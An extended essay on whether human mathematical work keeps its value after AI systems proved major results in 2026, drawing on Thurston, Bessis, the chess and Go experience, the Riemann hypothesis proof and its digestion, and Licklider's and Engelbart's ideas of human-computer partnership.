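Gowers suggested that future mathematicians might choose the best parts of a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write books about them. He then raised an objection that he applies to every proposal of this kind: "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" A later chatbot might ask a reader a few questions about her background and tastes and then write the ideal textbook for her.

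AI already does some of the work of explaining results. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how, within days of an AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people produced a version of the proof about 58 times shorter, a 265-page exposition, a 73-page readable account and an interactive map. People directed these projects, but AI did much of the drafting and checking. Readers of the 73-page account still had to take some steps on trust, so mathematicians had not fully digested the result. But the episode makes it hard to argue that machines can't do the explaining.

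In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT argue that AI will not make mathematicians obsolete, but they concede that it may eventually become better than people even at formulating questions and deciding which matter most. It therefore seems unwise to defend human inquiry by looking for a task that machines will never do well. Most defenders of human mathematics who make this concession appeal instead to the purpose of the work.

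### Understanding as the product

Thurston thought that mathematicians should ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than how they prove theorems, and he measured success by whether people could think more clearly as a result. He gave the example of a beginner who uses a computer to print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then finds that the list isn't what she wanted.

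Thurston interpreted the dispute over the four-colour theorem in the same way. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. Many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston believed that few really doubted the result, and that they wanted to understand why it was true.

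To show what understanding involves, he listed several ways to think of a derivative, the basic notion of calculus. It is the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what one sees when looking at the curve through an ever more powerful microscope. These ideas largely reduce to a single definition when written out formally. A person who understands derivatives can switch between these ways of thinking and knows which one will help with a given problem.

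Thurston had a personal stake in the matter because he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote him often forget this context. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. The warning is fair, since Thurston could learn a great deal from an informal conversation, whereas others may need a complete and reliable proof before they understand anything. But this disagreement is about how people come to understand mathematics, and both sides could still agree that people should understand it.

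If Thurston is right, the argument for pointlessness fails even if progress is valuable only for its products. If the product is human understanding, a machine can help a person learn, but it cannot do the learning for them.

### Bessis on theorems as currency

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, developed Thurston's view in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026). He argues that mathematicians used theorems as a currency. New concepts were the real achievement, but they are hard to judge, while anyone in the field can see that a famous problem has been solved. People could rarely solve such a problem without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence that they had found one.

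Bessis considers a theorem in one of his unpublished papers to be among his best, although it took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. If AI can prove theorems without first finding such definitions, a theorem is no longer evidence that anyone has had a new idea.

He goes further and claims that an unintelligible proof adds nothing to the body of mathematics, even when it is correct. He writes that the human brain is currently the only hardware that can make sense of mathematics and appreciate its value. One of his examples is a computer-checked version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres, which an AI company produced as 200,000 lines of code. Mathematicians could be sure the code was correct, but it gave them no clean definitions to reuse.

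This claim is too strong. People can stop searching for a counterexample to a verified theorem, and they can use it as a step in other proofs. Bessis himself allows that such proofs may have "significant residual value". He also expects that machines will probably surpass people at every part of mathematical creativity, including organising proofs. At that point brains would no longer be the only hardware able to make sense of proofs, and his case would have to rest on the value that understanding has for people. He defends that value by observing that people still go to the gym although industrial robots are much stronger.

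Bessis also makes an exception to this line of thought. He would find it rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations that govern hot plasma if this led to fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, a patient wants a drug that works, whether or not any human knows why. Etingof and Gerovitch list four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools, and developing people's minds. The claim that progress is valuable for its products seems right about providing tools but is clearly wrong about developing minds, and most sciences do some of both.

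### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede base a similar conclusion on the nature of proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), they argue that a proof gives people a reason for belief that doesn't depend on anyone's word, because a reader can in principle check each step herself. For this to work, they say, people must be able to understand and share the proof.

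The theorem has been settled, although the title of De Toffoli and Duede's paper suggests that it may not really have been. The day after the proof appeared, the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its main library confirmed that it was correct, though people found it almost unreadable, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. De Toffoli and Duede are best read as taking a position on what proofs are for.

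Even so, the appeal to trust is not decisive, and it may even favor the machine-checked proof. Anyone with the code can run the checker on their own computer, relying on the software and hardware but not on another mathematician's word. Readers of ordinary proofs routinely rely on other people, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, because they use results from fields they do not know.

In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich separates two uses of a proof: convincing people that a claim is true and helping them understand it. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, the philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue that a proof can have value for knowledge without being formally correct, or the reverse. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour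 theorem was wrong, but Appel and Haken built on its method a century later.

### Reasons to do what others do better

The remaining premise is that nobody has a reason to make something that others can make better. Economists would object that this ignores what else the better producer could do with the time. Suppose that in a week a machine can prove 100 theorems or write 10 textbook chapters, while a person can prove one theorem or write one chapter. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten theorems for each chapter it writes, while the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to write chapters while the machine proves theorems. This reason lasts only while machine time is scarce. If another copy of the machine costs almost nothing, one copy can prove theorems while another writes chapters.

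Enjoyment is a reason to do mathematics that doesn't depend on prices. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay by a researcher who had long loved thinking about mathematical questions, suggests that nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. Thurston said that people can feel this joy in rediscovering old mathematics as well as in finding something new, which is encouraging if machines will find most things first.

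Gowers loves the struggle with a hard problem, but he distrusts this defence because it seems to require the world to do mathematics the slow way for the enjoyment of a tiny fraction of the population. He is right that such enjoyment would be a poor reason to hold back useful results, and it may be a poor reason to pay professors. But the argument for pointlessness was that people would have no reason at all to carry on, and private pleasure is enough to refute that.

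The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman gives a more public reason in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He argues that if machines do most of the thinking, people can govern the result only if many of them can question what the machines produce. A society therefore needs mathematically trained people throughout government, industry and daily life, even if it no longer needs their theorems. This is a reason to preserve mathematical ability, which people mostly acquire by doing mathematics.

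Braverman also thinks that mathematicians are entitled to change their minds about what deserves praise. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon, nobody would blame the appraisers for lowering the price of gold by dinner. A machine can help to explore a question, he argues, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". A good enough machine might predict the decision, perhaps better than the mathematicians could, but people would still be the ones making it. Braverman's argument does not show that anyone else will care what they decide.

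### Human scientists as interpreters

Ted Chiang (2000) imagined such a world in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in Nature. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose brains their parents had altered before birth, now lead every science. They share findings directly from mind to mind, and ordinary brains cannot receive them. Human scientists have turned to interpretation. Some decipher the cryptic translations of metahuman papers, some take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and some observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. One group studies a collider under the Gobi Desert with a neutrino detector that metahumans also designed and that no human fully understands.

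In this world, almost nothing requires human research, and humans can probably no longer make original contributions to the frontier. They can still follow it to some extent, since recent experiments have confirmed one group's interpretation of some ten-year-old genetics papers. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post about the story, describes this kind of science as oddly familiar. Perhaps it should be, because scientists have always tried to work out the principles of things that nobody designed for them to understand.

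The story is mostly about whether the effort is pointless. Critics in it compare the interpreters to Native Americans trying to smelt bronze when European steel was readily available. The editor replies that the comparison would be better if humans were competing with metahumans, but there is plenty for everyone. That seems a good reply. Research into bronze can still teach people about metals, even though it is a waste as a way to obtain the best knife.

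The editor also argues that humans may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an adult's intelligence to the metahuman level. This argument is weaker, because it depends on the metahumans taking little interest in human concerns. If they paid close attention to what people wanted, they would think of the therapy too. Readers also have some reason to suspect wishful thinking, because the editor would lose their job if the critics were right.

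### An oracle nobody can follow

*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) describes PYTHIAGORA, a computer that the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined in 1999. It immediately and correctly answers "true" or "false" to any precise mathematical statement a user types in. Logicians have proved that no such computer can exist, but Rav wanted to know what mathematicians would lose if it did. If the only purpose of a proof were to establish the truth, they could stop proving things. Rav thought this would be a great loss, because proofs contain methods and connections that the theorem alone leaves out. This is why mathematicians often look for a second proof of something they already know.

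The machine could also supply proofs through yes-or-no answers. Its users could ask whether a statement has a formal proof of under a million symbols, then whether such a proof exists with its first symbol in the first half of the alphabet, and keep narrowing down each symbol in turn. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, six questions identify each symbol, so about six million questions would spell out the whole proof. But the users might understand the proof no better than the original "true", so an oracle can give true answers, and even complete proofs, without giving anyone insight.

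If an oracle could tell us which mathematical statements are true, people would no longer need to work that out themselves, but they would still have to decide what to ask and find explanations for the answers. The oracle would probably help human mathematics, since nobody would waste years trying to prove a false statement.

The danger is that people might be content with the oracle's answers and stop thinking, even though nothing about the oracle would force them to. SciLogs' *The Mathematician's Essay* reports a similar warning from Jeremy Avigad, who works on computer-checked mathematics. In his 2025 essay *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, he wrote that if we let AI draw its own conclusions and don't try to understand them, we would be "relinquishing agency over our practical decisions".

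### A teacher better than any human

Enayat remarks that Rav's machine looks rather modest beside today's AI, which can offer proofs, analogies and alternative explanations. Gowers imagines the extreme case, in which machines have solved a great many problems, nobody doubts the solutions, and a chatbot will explain any of them very well in as much or as little detail as the reader likes.

This machine would make more human work unnecessary than the oracle does. Mathematicians would lose the work of explaining and organising, which Tao and Gowers hoped they would take up. Yet new research would be easier to follow than ever, and ordinary people might understand more mathematics than most professors do now. This would be close to Clarke's future, in which people do science to understand and enjoy it. People would seldom be the first to discover anything, but they could continue to understand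 more, so whether human intellectual progress had ended would depend on what one counts as progress.

Even a perfect teacher may not be able to teach people everything. In any fixed formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. A teacher might convey the main idea of such a proof, if it has one, but no student could live long enough to read every step. Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about have only proofs this long.

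The number theorist Daniel Litt is hopeful that people can gain from such machines. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics, and argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing new mathematics depends on it less. But he thinks that understanding could also stall, and that this may be the more likely outcome if universities do not change.

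Gowers also worries that if everyone learned mathematics from a private machine, each person might know a different part of it and have nobody to discuss it with. He suggests that the machine could deliberately teach many people the same things, though he notes that a machine capable of such social engineering would raise its own safety problems. People could also give themselves shared material to discuss by agreeing to study the same book.

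## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics once machines were ahead

Chess and Go players have lived for years with machines that play far better than they do, so their experience is some guide to what people do after a machine overtakes them. The chess record is longer, going back nearly thirty years to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, but the effects are better measured in Go, where researchers can compare professional moves from before and after the machines arrived. Mathematics is a closer test of whether human intellectual progress becomes obsolete because, unlike either game, it is a form of inquiry. However, machines pulled ahead in mathematics only in 2026, and the few months since then are too short a period to show what people will do over a generation.

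### Chess players kept playing

Clarke was right that people would keep playing chess. A free program on a phone now easily beats the world champion, yet the championship is still a match between two people, and tournaments ban computer help. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Those figures count accounts rather than regular players, and the pandemic and a popular television drama contributed a lot to the growth, but the machines clearly did not put people off playing.

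Players also learned from the machines. Grandmasters have long used chess programs to prepare their openings. In 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its games surprised experts, partly because it would give up pieces for benefits that came only many moves later. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that it had influenced his play.

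In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn chess ideas unique to AlphaZero. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a second program could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and tried a new set. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

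The result is encouraging but small. Each grandmaster saw only a few dozen positions, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The correct answer was also defined as the move AlphaZero would play, so a player could improve by getting a feel for the moves it tends to choose without being able to explain the idea behind them.

### Professional Go improved

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game became famous because hardly any professional would have considered it. Lee retired three years later and said that AI could not be defeated.

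Other professional Go players got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They simulated 58 billion game patterns with a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed more often from previously played sequences, and their new moves were more likely than before to be good.

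Players could have raised their scores by memorising the program's openings, without becoming better thinkers. Henrik Karlsson's essay *After AI beat them, professional go players got better and more creative* (2023) attributes about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised, and the rest to moves that differed from the program's choice. The big gains came about eighteen months after AlphaGo's victory, he notes, when a free program called Leela Zero let players examine a strong machine's evaluations for themselves. If he is right, the professionals learned much more from studying a machine's evaluations than from losing to one.

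A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better online training. But after more than sixty flat years, the sharp rise came just as strong programs became available, and it is hard to explain without them.

### Why games are an imperfect guide

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, consider the suggestion that mathematicians should "keep playing", as chess players did, and think it is partly right. Following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, they distinguish the aim of a game, which is to win, from the reason for playing it. Nobody plays the party game Twister for the sake of winning, and a person can play a fine game of Go and lose. But they regard the suggestion as a needless retreat for mathematics, because following it would mean accepting that mathematics was a contest and that people have lost it. In their view, mathematicians also build theories, ask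 questions, connect distant subjects and train one another, and none of these activities is a contest.

Mathematicians are worse placed than chess players in some other respects. Once a machine has proved a theorem, no person can be the first to prove it, whereas two people can still play a new game of chess. Chess players can ban computers because the result matters to nobody outside the game, but an engineer who needs an answer will not wait for a person to find it. Professional players also earn part of their living from spectators and sponsors who want to see humans compete, and few people would pay to watch a mathematician work.

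Chess and Go show that people will keep doing difficult things that machines do better, and that they can improve by studying the machines. The games are much weaker evidence that anyone will pay people to make discoveries.

### From test problems to Navier-Stokes

AI mathematics was hard to judge at the start of 2026, because companies announced successes and seldom mentioned failures. To make it easier to judge, the First Proof project collected research problems that mathematicians had solved without ever putting the solutions online. Four AI systems built on models available to the public in late May attempted the second batch of ten problems, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and exposition. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens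 to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The score combines four systems, so any one of them may have done worse. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, also objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project that was judging their products, with their donations going to research grants for the referees. The directors were unpaid, but the funding was still a conflict of interest. However, the results of the next six months make it unlikely that lenient refereeing explains the score.

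People chose the First Proof problems and already knew the answers, but in May an OpenAI model settled a question that nobody had answered. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model showed that the number can grow faster than that. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true.

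In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if a map given by polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Anyone who knows some algebra can check their three-dimensional counterexample by hand, but it was much harder to see where it had come from. Tao wrote a "digestion" to explain it, and Weinreich notes that he openly drew on AI-generated thoughts to do so.

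OpenAI followed in August with ten more results. One of them, a lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent (a close relative of the determinant), started an argument about what counts as new. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson called it the result that excited him most. Commenters on his blog replied that it applied methods known since the 1980s and that stronger bounds already existed for other polynomials. One complained that an AI company had used up an ideal project for a student. Aaronson asked why, in that case, nobody had improved the bound for the permanent in decades. Both sides have a point, since a result can be technically unsurprising even though everyone missed it, and many young researchers learn to do research through projects of that size.

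On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI proved that it can by showing that, under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the company's mathematicians directed about 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours.

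Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a related result at almost the same time. They also relied heavily on AI, but Tao (2026) describes a much larger human contribution. Their proof extended an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form before events forced them to publish early, and Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao by phone.

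Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that he feared a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem could contaminate it as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so a solution would not change weather forecasting, and its value lay mostly in what people would learn by finding it. What OpenAI released gives some support to this fear. The company published a 166-page manuscript and a proof in Lean, but Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean proof settles the theorem, but someone who studies the manuscript is not studying the argument that the computer checked.

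In October OpenAI released 377 results at once. Most came from a single prompt, and humans did almost nothing to find those proofs. Just under half came with Lean proofs, according to Pagel, who doubts that anyone fully understands many of them.

Pagel also used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, with no recorded use of AI. In 2026, thirteen were solved, all with AI. Three of the thirteen were not yet on the list and one is a theory in physics, so the exact number means little, but the increase is far too large to be explained by how the problems were counted.

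### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are spread out. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a rate that mathematicians can predict on average, and the hypothesis implies that the true count always stays close to the prediction. Formally, it concerns the zeta function, a function of a complex number *s* that encodes information about the primes. The hypothesis is that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only when *s* has real part ½. Mathematicians had believed this for more than a century and proved hundreds of theorems that depend on it.

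Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, after months of work with Claude. He had steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler case they already understood. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable, so he released only the Lean code, which had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and which no one had read in full.

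Mathematicians did not need to read it to know that it was right. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

1. The statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
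4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it.

Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The fastest checker took just over three minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used an AI tool, Claude Code, to run the checks, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs.

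A proof of the same theorem written without AI came out on the same day and fared worse. Alessandro Masullo's draft was 940 pages long, and an expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems within about eight hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements false as printed and one essential step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed what it set out to prove.

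### Who did the digesting

Volunteers first tried to trim Alpöge's code and found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting unused code would have removed about 8 per cent at most and that even this trimmed version never compiled, so making the proof much shorter required rethinking it.

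On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten proof produced with Claude. It comes in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with notes and a guide, and a compact edition of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original and passed every check. Others tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language.

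| Work | Who directed it | AI that helped write it | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten Lean proof | Luke Sernau and colleagues, Anthropic | Claude | Still code, even in the readable edition |
| 265-page guide | Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | Claude, Codex and Gemini | Rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove |
| 73-page account | Jimmie Adriazola, Arizona State University | Claude | Takes some steps on trust |

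These efforts did produce a rough idea of how the proof works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into three steps. The first and hardest shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a bound slightly above the square root of *x*, throughout ranges of *x* that lie arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero with real part above ½ would affect those sums in a way that the bound rules out. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function: any zero on one side of the line with real part ½ has a partner on the other, so there can be none on either side.

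An interested reader can follow that outline, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling holds, which is nearly all of the difficulty. Rubinstein's guide has the same gap. It derives the hypothesis from the ceiling and reduces the ceiling to thirteen further claims. A few days after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

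Within a week, machines were doing much of the work of digesting the proof, in the sense of producing shorter and clearer texts. Mathematicians had barely begun to digest it in the fuller sense of understanding it, teaching it and building on it. Torres quotes Aaronson as expecting that distilling the ideas will take years. The speed of the rewriting suggests it could be quicker, although a program can shorten a proof by a factor of 58 without improving anyone's understanding.

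Mathematicians used the proof before they understood it. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a wider version of the hypothesis, covering whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) compared three results from that November by how well people had digested them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that an ideal fluid without friction can break down with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster had done the same for Navier-Stokes; their strategy was clear, but the paper still needed work. The Riemann proof was the least digested. All three relied heavily on AI, so they differed mainly in how much work people had put into the writing.

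### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

If machine proofs are hard to follow, one reason may be that AI constructs them differently from people. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry text whose 465 propositions build on one another from a few definitions and assumptions. They had three models prove every proposition using only what came before it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The team then compared the earlier results cited in each proof with those cited in Thomas Heath's standard English edition.

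The team measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of citations they share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is two out of four, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between AI proofs and about 0.37 between AI proofs and Heath's. About 40 per cent of the AI citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. The team calls this style "building from the ground up". A person tends to cite a useful theorem they have already proved, while the models more often went back to the foundations.

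This fits the complaint that AI proofs dwell on trivial steps, but the evidence for a distinct AI style is weaker than the headline figures make it look. The figure of 0.68 comes from three runs of the same model, which would be expected to resemble one another, although the team found a similar pattern across models. Euclid's own proofs leave the 132 definitions in the *Elements* largely uncited, whereas the models were told to list everything they used. About 68 per cent of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's logical route and differed only in level of detail. The models also differed from one another, with Fable taking a truly different route for 34 propositions and Astra for 161. Above all, the study compares the models with only one human author, and two modern geometers working separately might differ just as much from Euclid and from each other.

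### Grief, opposition and the case against racing

After the Navier-Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) found grief, confusion and fear in many of the responses. Two days after the announcement, about 150 people at Berkeley heard Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for Axiom, warn students that their profession might not exist when they graduated. They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

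In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compared the proof's arrival to AlphaGo's move 37, and to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window had gone and that the other landmarks might soon follow. Many mathematicians felt this kind of loss because they had grown up with the problem, even though hardly anyone had doubted that the hypothesis was true.

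Some mathematicians organised in response to AI. Weinreich, who argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, lists responses from a single month. More than 100 mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics. A group of winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, published a statement describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, which about 8,000 people endorsed. Nine leading mathematicians set up a group to advise the companies.

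Weinreich rejects the idea that mathematicians can stop finding proofs and just digest the machine's. He thinks they come to understand a proof by writing it, so those who only read will understand less. He compares mathematicians who let AI both write and explain the proofs to a chess beginner who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The beginner is guaranteed either a win or two draws, but is only a messenger, and nobody would admire the result as the beginner's own. The comparison fits well for someone who publishes an AI's explanation without following it, but it is unfair to a reader who comes to understand the argument, since the beginner learns little from copying.

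Etingof and Gerovitch draw the opposite lesson. "There is no race with AI to win," they tell young mathematicians, in a passage McBurnett quotes. They believe the "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first and then have a lasting claim to the result, is ending. They would replace it with judgement, explanation and care for a shared subject, and they expect AI to help people find new questions. They quote the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, who on his hundredth birthday that September spoke of the pleasure of watching mathematics move forward. Etingof has worked part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

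Their advice makes sense for someone with a secure position, which both of them have. A graduate student needs a job, and hiring committees have so far chosen people largely for being first to a result. Weinreich asks why a university would pay people to do research that it could get from a machine, and the pleasure of watching mathematics advance doesn't give the university a reason to. Etingof and Gerovitch think that teaching and exposition should now earn the recognition that theorems used to bring. Whether they do will depend on the people who hire and fund mathematicians.

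## Whether a thinking machine is a tool or a successor

Mathematicians in 2026 disagreed about whether AI was helping or replacing them. Computer scientists had been having a similar argument since about 1960, over whether to build machines that think or machines that help people think. If AI only helps people think, better machines will improve human thinking, and the fear of being left behind is misplaced.

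### Partners and clerks

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described how he had tried to record how he spent his working time. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the answer as soon as he had finished. He was the only subject and admitted that he might not be typical, but he concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people.

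J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers, which he compared to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the calculating, plotting and testing in between. He wanted the two to work together from moment to moment, because people often cannot state a problem properly until they have started working on it.

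Licklider thought many systems of his day fell short of this. Engineers had tried to automate everything, failed, and left human operators to do whatever the machine could not. He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines", since the people in them were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He guessed that people might have 15 years to enjoy the partnership, though it could be 10 or 500. He is often counted among the founders of the view that computers should extend human thought, but he saw no conflict between that view and expecting machines to eventually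 think better without us.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) was interested in how much further people could go with a computer's help. He imagined an architect designing a hillside building on a screen, assisted by a computer he called the "clerk". The architect tries out a shape, looks at it from the road above, and moves it five feet. The clerk calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect has all the ideas and makes all the decisions, but the computer lets him consider far more possibilities than he could with a pencil.

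Engelbart argued that people already depend on four kinds of help: physical objects, language, methods of working, and the training needed to use the other three. He wanted to improve the whole system, including the trained person. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness, and he expected better tools and methods to bring gains as large as those in travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. He also planned to use each gain to achieve the next, starting with tools for computer programmers. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the people improve along with the machines.

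The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly announced that he and his colleagues would make machines intelligent and even conscious, and Engelbart replied, "What are you going to do for the people?" Afflictor's *If We're Lucky, They'll Keep Us As Pets* reproduces the story from a book by the journalist John Markoff, who took it from Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994). Kelly wrote only that the two men were "reputed" to have said this at MIT in the 1950s, so the exchange may never have happened. He sided with Minsky, though he later called superhuman AI a myth.

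### Otto's notebook

Licklider and Engelbart assumed that a person and a computer are separate things that work together. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that a tool can be part of the mind of the person who uses it. (This is the same David Chalmers who later set out the argument for superintelligence.)

Clark and Chalmers give an example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant in the player's brain rotated the shape, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Philosophers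 call this the parity principle, which holds that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens elsewhere.

Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler describes as the more contentious part. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see the exhibition too, so he looks up the address in his notebook and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

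Not everything a person looks up is part of their mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of four features:

1. He always has it and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

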